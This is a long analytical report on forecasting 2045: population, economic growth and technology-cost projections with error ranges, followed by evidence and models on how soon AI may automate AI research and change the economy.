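Population, output per person and the costs of established technologies are good things to project first, because they have long records and usually change slowly or at a fairly steady rate. These projections provide a baseline, which most old forecasts lacked, so that any effect of AI can be seen as a departure from it. The central numbers are easy to find or calculate, and most of the work is deciding how wide the ranges around them should be.

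### Population

Nearly everyone who will be an adult in 2045 is already alive. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to today's youthful age structure. That age structure would keep the population growing for decades even if each generation had only enough children to replace itself. The UN's central projection for mid-2045 is 9.44 billion people, up from 8.30 billion in 2026, according to yearly figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

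The UN's past projections of world population have been accurate. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared the UN's projections for the year 2000, made from 1958 onward, with the UN's later estimate. The average error was 2.8%, and the worst projection, from 1968, was 7% too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) looked at projections since 1968 and found that most were within 1–2% and none was off by more than 5%.

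The two studies differ partly because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. In 1998 it expected 6.06 billion people in 2000, but it now estimates there were 6.17 billion. The 1958 projection of 6.28 billion therefore looked 3.6% too high in 1998 but looks only 1.8% too high today. A forecast of the 2045 population should name the edition of the estimates it will be judged against.

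Projections of world population are accurate partly because the errors for different countries cancel out, and because migration doesn't change the total. Projections for single countries are less accurate. The National Research Council found that 20-year projections had an average error of 4% for countries of 100 million people or more and 19% for those under a million. The UN got even the direction of net migration right in only 60% of cases.

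Accuracy also varies by age group. For large regions, projections of the working-age population were within about 2% of the actual figure. But in 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over, because births fell faster and old people lived longer than it had assumed. A finance ministry can therefore trust the projected number of workers in 2045 more than the projected number of pensioners in their eighties.

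If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 2.8% implies that the 80% credible interval for world population is roughly 4.5% either way, or 9.0 to 9.9 billion. There is some reason to lower this range slightly, since all the projections for 2000 were too high and the UN has cut its figure for 2100 by 6% in a decade, largely because of unexpectedly low fertility in China and other big countries. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, describes a case in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion by 2053. An interval of 8.9 to 9.8 billion seems reasonable if no catastrophe kills hundreds of millions of people. That risk needs a separate probability.

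The same 6% revision had a much larger effect on the forecast of whether the world's population will peak this century. Ten years ago the UN put the chance at 30%, and it now puts it at 80%. When the central projection is close to a threshold, a small change in it can reverse a yes-or-no forecast, so reporting the projected quantity along with the probability is safer.

### Output per person

Economic growth is much less predictable, because its long-run average can drift. Productivity might grow quickly for one generation and slowly for the next, and nobody can tell from a few decades of data whether a slow period is temporary. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) devised a method that allows for this drift when calculating ranges for average growth over 10 to 75 years.

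Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) extended the approach to many countries at once in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. Their model uses data from 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to estimate how output per person moves together across countries. Each country's own record is short compared with the forecast horizon, so evidence from the others narrows its forecast range. The ranges for a century ahead are still very wide. Müller and colleagues also found that some countries converge with the rest so slowly that a hundred years of data might not show it. A scenario in which poor countries have caught up by 2045 therefore needs a specific reason for it.

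Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of experts with a statistical method. Their main estimate is that global output per person will grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (On a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the centre.) That is considerably more uncertainty than earlier forecasts implied. For example, US officials estimating the cost of climate change had relied on five scenarios of population and output. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports that critics found those scenarios too narrow to reflect the true uncertainty.

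These numbers allow a first estimate of 2045, but only an approximate one, because they describe a ninety-year average. Growth of 2.1% a year for twenty years multiplies output per person by 1.5. The 80% interval for the growth rate, 0.7% to 3.5%, gives a multiple between 1.15 and 2.0. The population should grow by about 15% from 2025 to 2045, so total world output would be between 1.3 and 2.3 times its 2025 level, with a central value of about 1.7.

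On the same assumptions, the world economy has about a one in 200 chance of more than tripling, because output per person would have to grow by 4.9% a year. Someone who puts the chance at 30% may be justified, but they are relying almost entirely on something absent from the historical data, such as very rapid automation by AI.

Published ranges often cover 68% of outcomes rather than 80%. For example, *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a median of 1.5% a year for American output growth and a 68% interval of 0.7% to 2.3%. The matching 80% interval would be about 0.5% to 2.5%.

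### Technology costs as a random walk

The costs of different technologies follow very different paths. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and American nuclear power is two or three times as expensive as it was in its early years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far anyone could have relied on such trends to continue.

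The model uses the natural logarithm of cost, so a 10% fall counts the same whether the starting cost is $100 or $1. Each year, log cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. Mathematicians call this a random walk with drift, where the drift is the average yearly change. The older approach of fitting a straight line to the logs assumes that costs soon return to the line, and it gave less accurate forecasts.

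Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *m* the number of past yearly changes in the data and *t* the number of years ahead. The variance of the error in the forecast of log cost, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *K*²*t* part comes from future shocks. They are independent and each has a variance of *K*², so over *t* years their variances add up to *K*²*t*. The *K*²*t*²/*m* part comes from error in the estimated trend. The estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The same error recurs every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. Uncertainty about the trend adds little to a forecast for next year, but it adds as much as the future shocks when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back.

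Solar modules have a *K* of about 0.15. With 20 years of data and a 20-year horizon, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.95. Raising *e* (2.718) to the power 0.95 gives 2.6, so a cost one standard deviation from the central forecast is 2.6 times higher or lower. A forecaster who treated the past trend as exactly known would leave out the second 20, get a standard deviation of 0.67, and report a factor of only about 2.

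*K* is also an estimate, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). In the example, this correction raises the standard deviation only from 0.95 to 1.00, but it matters much more for a technology with six or seven years of data.

The estimated trend depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out, so it helps to check that neither year was unusual. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to the 16 years that they could test well, which supports using the whole record.

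### How the formula did in tests

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer. They made hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, with only the data available then. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

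The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. One year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so good and bad years take longer to cancel out. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this resemblance and set it at 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The right value is uncertain, because estimates from the individual cost records average only about 0.25, though that value fits the errors badly.

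The table shows the effect on a product that costs $100 today and whose cost has been falling by about 10% a year. The central forecast after 20 years is $13.50 in every row.

| What the calculation includes | Standard deviation of log cost | One standard deviation, as a factor | 80% interval for the cost | Chance it costs more than today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 0.67 | 2.0 | $5.70–$32 | 0.1% |
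| Future shocks and an uncertain trend | 0.95 | 2.6 | $4.00–$46 | 1.8% |
| The same, with similar shocks in neighbouring years | 1.28 | 3.6 | $2.60–$70 | 6% |

The last column changes most. Ignoring both complications makes a cost increase over 20 years look almost impossible, but the tests suggest a chance of about one in seventeen. The bottom row is the best default for a 2045 forecast.

The evidence at 20 years is thinner than the total of 6,391 forecasts suggests. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year test, and the 79-year record for American milk supplies almost half of those tests. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight leaves the overall results much the same, but they also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave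 out nuclear power, so the tests probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Even so, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

When a technology's cost is volatile, the forecast range soon becomes too wide to use. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year between 2001 and the mid-2010s, but its *K* was 0.83. Extending that trend by 20 years divides the cost by about 20 million, and one standard deviation, even by the simpler formula, is a factor of more than 400 either way. The central figure is hardly believable, since someone still has to collect the sample and pay for the chemicals. In such cases, the forecaster should identify the parts that the cheapest possible version would need and treat their cost as a floor.

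A forecast of a technology's cost does not show how widely people will use it. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2026, its share is still far below that. They gave no error range for the 20% figure and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

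### Experts' ranges are too narrow

For energy technologies, at least, random-walk models have forecast costs better than engineers have, though many forecasters would rather ask an engineer. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. It does the same for forecasts made from the same past dates with two simple models. One extends the trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond do. The other uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

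The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were still generally narrower than the models'. Farmer and Lafond likewise noted that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with the range Farmer and Lafond had forecast for solar modules. But on the narrower question of whether modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030, another group of experts gave probabilities broadly similar to the model's.

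Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. American forecasts of nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasts of solar power and battery costs have been too high, and *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic.

Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies that Meng and colleagues studied, probably because government policies and growing markets changed the energy sector. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered one period and energy technologies whose costs are linked. In Farmer and Lafond's longer and more varied record, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than the trend. Together, these results are a reason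 to widen the range, but at best a weak reason to move its centre.

Experts are more useful when asked questions that match their knowledge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The method is sensible for a technology with little cost history, such as a new kind of reactor or gene therapy.

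A projection from a single model, however careful, does not account for the possibility that the model is the wrong one. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen from water and finds that reasonable models can give materially different costs even when they assume the same rate of learning. For instance, one model may assume that costs at a factory in China fall with experience gained at every factory in the world, while another counts only experience gained nearby. Forecasters can guard against this with little effort by running two or three models and using a range that covers all the results.

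### Breaks in the trend

A projection of this kind cannot predict a break in the trend. Farmer and Lafond point out that some of their technologies went through breaks, so the measured errors already include the effect of ordinary breaks. But most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and their prices come largely from a book published in 1972, so the tests stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of the chemicals' main raw material.

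Advanced AI could cause a larger break by speeding up research, design and construction in many industries at once. If the $100 product gets cheaper by 10% a year until 2031 and AI then doubles the rate of improvement, it would cost about $3.30 by 2045 instead of $13.50. That cost is inside the 80% interval in the table's bottom row, and under the model, the chance of a cost at least that low is about 14%, so the range for a single technology may be wide enough to cover quite a strong effect of AI.

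This range is too narrow for many technologies together. If the costs of ten products varied independently, the chance that all ten would fall that far below trend would be less than one in 100 million, but a general speed-up from AI would make that the expected result. Anyone who combines separate cost projections into a picture of 2045 will therefore badly underestimate the chance that nearly everything becomes cheap together, or that a shortage of chips or electricity makes many things expensive at once.

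The practical approach is to make two sets of conditional forecasts, one in which past rates of improvement continue and one in which AI changes them. Each set should apply the same assumption to every technology, though the changed rates should still differ by technology. Farmer and Lafond report that, in work with other colleagues, they found remarkably flat prices for more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed as much as tenfold over a century that included electrification and computing. AI that halves the cost of designing and assembling a battery may have much less effect on the price of the metals in it.

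## Estimating how fast AI will advance

Population and technology costs mostly follow trends that predate AI, but AI may change its own trend. If AI can do the research that improves AI, each improvement makes the next one easier, and decades of ordinary progress might happen in a few years. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate when AI will be able to do most AI research without people, and how fast progress will be after that.

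### Four ways to estimate the date

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence, 13 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey. Researchers therefore seem to react to progress more than they foresee it. Predictions of AGI by members of the public on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have moved even further. According to Sarma and colleagues, these forecasts went from about 50 years away to five years away as of 2025.

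Compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with a given ability, and when a company could afford that much. The trends in chips and investment are fairly well measured, but the amount of computation required is largely a guess. The fourth method extends the trend in a measurement of what AI can do until it reaches a level the forecaster considers high enough.

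Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are less independent than they look, because everyone who uses them has seen the same AI models come out.

### Extending METR's task lengths

METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. It rates each task's difficulty by how long people took, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A three-hour result means the model succeeds at the chosen rate on tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model takes.

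Anthropic's Mythos preview had an 80% length of about three hours in May 2026. If AI could replace software engineers once the 80% length reached a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, the length would have to grow 667-fold, which is 9.4 doublings. That would take 38 months if the length doubles every 4 months, or 52 months if it doubles every 5.5 months. The table also includes a stricter requirement of three working years.

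| Task length needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | Mid-2029 | Late summer 2030 |
| Three working years | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

The earliest and latest dates are about two years apart, which matters a lot when planning for 2030 but much less when forecasting 2045. The one-year milestone would be delayed until 2045 only if the doubling time lengthened to an average of about two years.

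Errors in the measured lengths also affect the date less than their size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human times could make the lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. At the faster rate, that moves the date by only five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

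The required task length is the weakest part of the calculation. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and its *Notes* page reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes a standard benchmark's tests. So an AI that succeeds at year-long test tasks might still be a poor replacement for an engineer.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model starts with a similar extrapolation and adds the effect of automation on research. It works roughly as follows:

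1. It defines a milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
2. It estimates how much "effective compute" the milestone requires, meaning computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The first version based this entirely on METR's task lengths.
3. It projects when effective compute will reach that level. As AI does more of the coding and research, algorithms improve faster, which brings the date forward.
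4. It continues to later milestones, including the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, and then AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The authors add their own judgement to the model's output. Their median dates moved earlier throughout 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
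|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Task lengths growing faster |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New evidence from coding speed-up and revenue |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgement about what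 an automated coder must be able to do, and it would have brought his date forward even if the measurements had stayed the same.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted alternatives to task lengths, because it was unclear which length, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially.

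Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of the current speed-up. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the date by almost two years, to the spring of 2030.

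Staff surveys are weak evidence for the higher figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. It also noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

The third method uses revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

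All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only modest support, because each method extends the same recent period of fast growth. The forecasters' ranges also differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an automated coder ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. So in August, Lifland still saw more than a 10% chance that an automated coder would not exist by 2045.

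### The November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, changed the forecasts most. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

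Lifland and colleagues take the study to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from the extreme end of a model that had just forecast badly, and they do not yet know why.

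The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a one-time gain that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, long before AI could do much research. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should now level off, whereas it should keep rising through 2027 if AI is causing the acceleration.

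### OpenAI's loss and its agents

One of the two kinds of evidence OpenAI has published is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this loss is the key to understanding AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation, would suggest a slowdown instead.

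The drop may be partly OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

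Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In 2026, by contrast, loss has broken its trend while two broad capability indices have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to the summary in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The seven-fold figure is therefore poor evidence that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

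OpenAI also has evidence from its agents' work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

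The doubling in seven months is striking, but it may not measure the agents' improvement accurately, because staff choose which tasks to give them. The figures understate the improvement if staff now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have learned what agents are good at. The volume of agents' output is an even rougher guide to progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were already producing more than three days of research output for each human day in September, but progress need not grow in proportion to output.

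### What agents still do badly

Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML, improved no faster than before. The test allows models only five attempts to write working code and no external tools. This may explain the difference, because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

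Agents do worst at work that requires original ideas or judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but they may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

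METR's results are good evidence against full automation of AI research today. They are weaker evidence about 2030, because models have often gone from failing a test to nearly solving it within a year or two.

### Will progress feed on itself?

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach it, how fast AI will improve, and how fast society will change in response. Most forecasters hold some version of one of three views on the first two questions.

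On one view, automating AI research will create a feedback loop that makes progress much faster, possibly leading to superintelligence within a year or so. Whether that happens depends on whether AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency lets it do twice as much research in the same time, and that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 15 and 19 months, and only those three fit into four years.

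Nobody has measured these numbers well. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the METR study shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. He considers an explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

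**A new paradigm.** Others think that current methods will level off before AI can replace researchers, and that going further will take a new idea as important as those that produced today's models. The failures at judgement and at designing new tests support this view. So does a test based on theories of human intelligence, cited by Sarma and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored 57% of a well-educated adult's score and showed serious weaknesses in long-term memory. But GPT-4 had scored 27%, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Even if a new paradigm is necessary, finding it need not take decades. Large-scale training in reasoning arrived in 2024 and sped up progress within months, and AI may now help to find the next paradigm.

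**Limits on compute, data or experiments.** A third group expects automation to help but to run into shortages of other inputs. Davidson thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this view, that extra labour hardly helps without more chips. He thinks chips could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms also improve results only in very large training runs, so AI researchers would have to wait for expensive experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this to slow the loop only a little, but his conclusion relies on a guess about how companies measure progress.

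Better data may contribute more to AI progress than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used far less computation than leading companies do, but if the result holds at their scale, an AI that is brilliant at designing models could still be held back by a lack of good data. AI can also write and filter data, though, which might ease that shortage.

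The limits on compute and data seem more likely to slow the feedback loop than to prevent it. They matter most for how far AI gets in the first few years after it automates research, because by 2045 companies would have had time to build more chip factories and power stations.

### The expert panel's slower forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much slower change than the AI Futures Project does. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert predicted that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car. The panel's later forecast, described earlier, implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

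Part of this gap comes from definitions, since the panel counts AGI only once it is on sale and within a cost limit. But the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will advance. The panel has the advantage of a wider range of opinion, while the AI Futures team is small and known for expecting fast progress. On the other hand, most forecasters have underestimated AI recently, and the AI Futures team revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons. Its view should count for more than the panel's on when AI will automate research, but for less on how quickly the rest of the economy will follow, which its model does not address.

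### From the date of the break to 2045

A forecaster can combine the two groups' views into a rough probability that AI will be able to automate most AI research by the end of 2045. The August ranges of the three AI Futures authors imply an average probability of about 90% for an automated coder by then, and the panel's numbers imply perhaps 35% for AGI. Weighting the authors at three quarters and the panel at one quarter gives 76%.

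That figure needs some adjustment because automating research is harder than automating coding but easier than the panel's AGI, and the evidence since August has mostly pointed to earlier dates. The figure is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing the work, but Pachocki and Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) are both discussing shared limits on the pace of development. Still, a slowdown would have to last well over a decade to delay research automation past 2045, so a probability of about 85% that it happens by then seems reasonable.

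Most of a 2045 forecast should therefore describe a world in which AI has been doing its own research for years. If that began in 2028, the world will have had 17 years to respond, and if it began in 2032, 13 years. The exact year matters less than whether the feedback loop continued, who controlled the resulting systems, and how quickly companies and governments put them to use. The remaining 15% needs its own scenario, in which AI is far better than today's but people still lead the research.

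## Estimating how fast AI will change the economy

Estimating how much AI will have changed the economy by 2045 is even harder than estimating when it will take over AI research. If AI and robots surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist expects the American economy to grow by about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. In some economic models, machines that can do all human work lead to growth of 18% a year or more.

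### Why the economy can lag behind AI

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight reasons why people might keep doing work that machines could do. Korinek expects four to fade. Machines take time to build and distribute, some jobs depend on know-how that nobody has written down, customers may not trust a machine, and the law reserves certain jobs, such as judge, for humans. The other four may last longer because they depend on people wanting a human. Parents may prefer a human child-minder, fans may prefer human footballers, believers may want a human priest, and someone has to judge whether AI is acting on human values. A forecaster can ask which of these reasons will still apply in each main industry in 2045. Korinek expects car makers and consultancies to replace workers sooner than governments do, because they face more competition.

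The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption, they argue, can go only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, as it did when factories switched to electricity. They expect it to be slower still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, AI may eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades. The argument is weaker if new companies run mostly by AI can displace existing ones, because the new companies would have no old ways of working to change.

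Tasks that AI can't do also limit growth. Suppose that all production needs a fixed mix of tasks, that AI does 70% of the work for nothing, and that the workers it displaces all move to the other 30%. Output can then rise at most 3.3-fold, which is 6.2% a year over twenty years. If AI did 99% of the work, the limit would be 100-fold, or 26% a year. Real economies are more flexible, since people can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't, but the last few tasks AI can't do still limit growth far more than their number suggests.

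Automating physical work also takes machines that haven't been built yet. If companies had a million capable robots in 2032 and doubled the number every year, they would have about a billion by 2042. If doubling took two years, they would reach a billion in 2052. Both growth rates are guesses, but they show how a forecast for 2045 can depend on how fast companies can build factories, even after the software is ready.

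### What economists and others forecast

The most detailed survey on the subject is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first on the basis of everything they believed and then assuming each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

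- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

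An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but it doesn't have to be in use yet. The scenarios therefore describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge deployment for themselves.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The superforecasters gave 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public gave 41%, 41% and 18%. Karger and colleagues usually combine the two groups of AI professionals as "AI experts". This combined group gave the slow scenario 38% and also thought the rapid one least likely.

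The table shows the median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date shown. Participation is the share of adults working or looking for work, and the wealth share is the fraction of all household wealth that the richest 10% of households own.

| Outcome and latest figure | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (2.4%) | Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
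| | AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| | Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| | Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Participation (62.6%) | Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| | AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| | Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| | Public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth share (71.2%) | Economists | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
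| | AI experts | 72.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| | Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| | Public | 72.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

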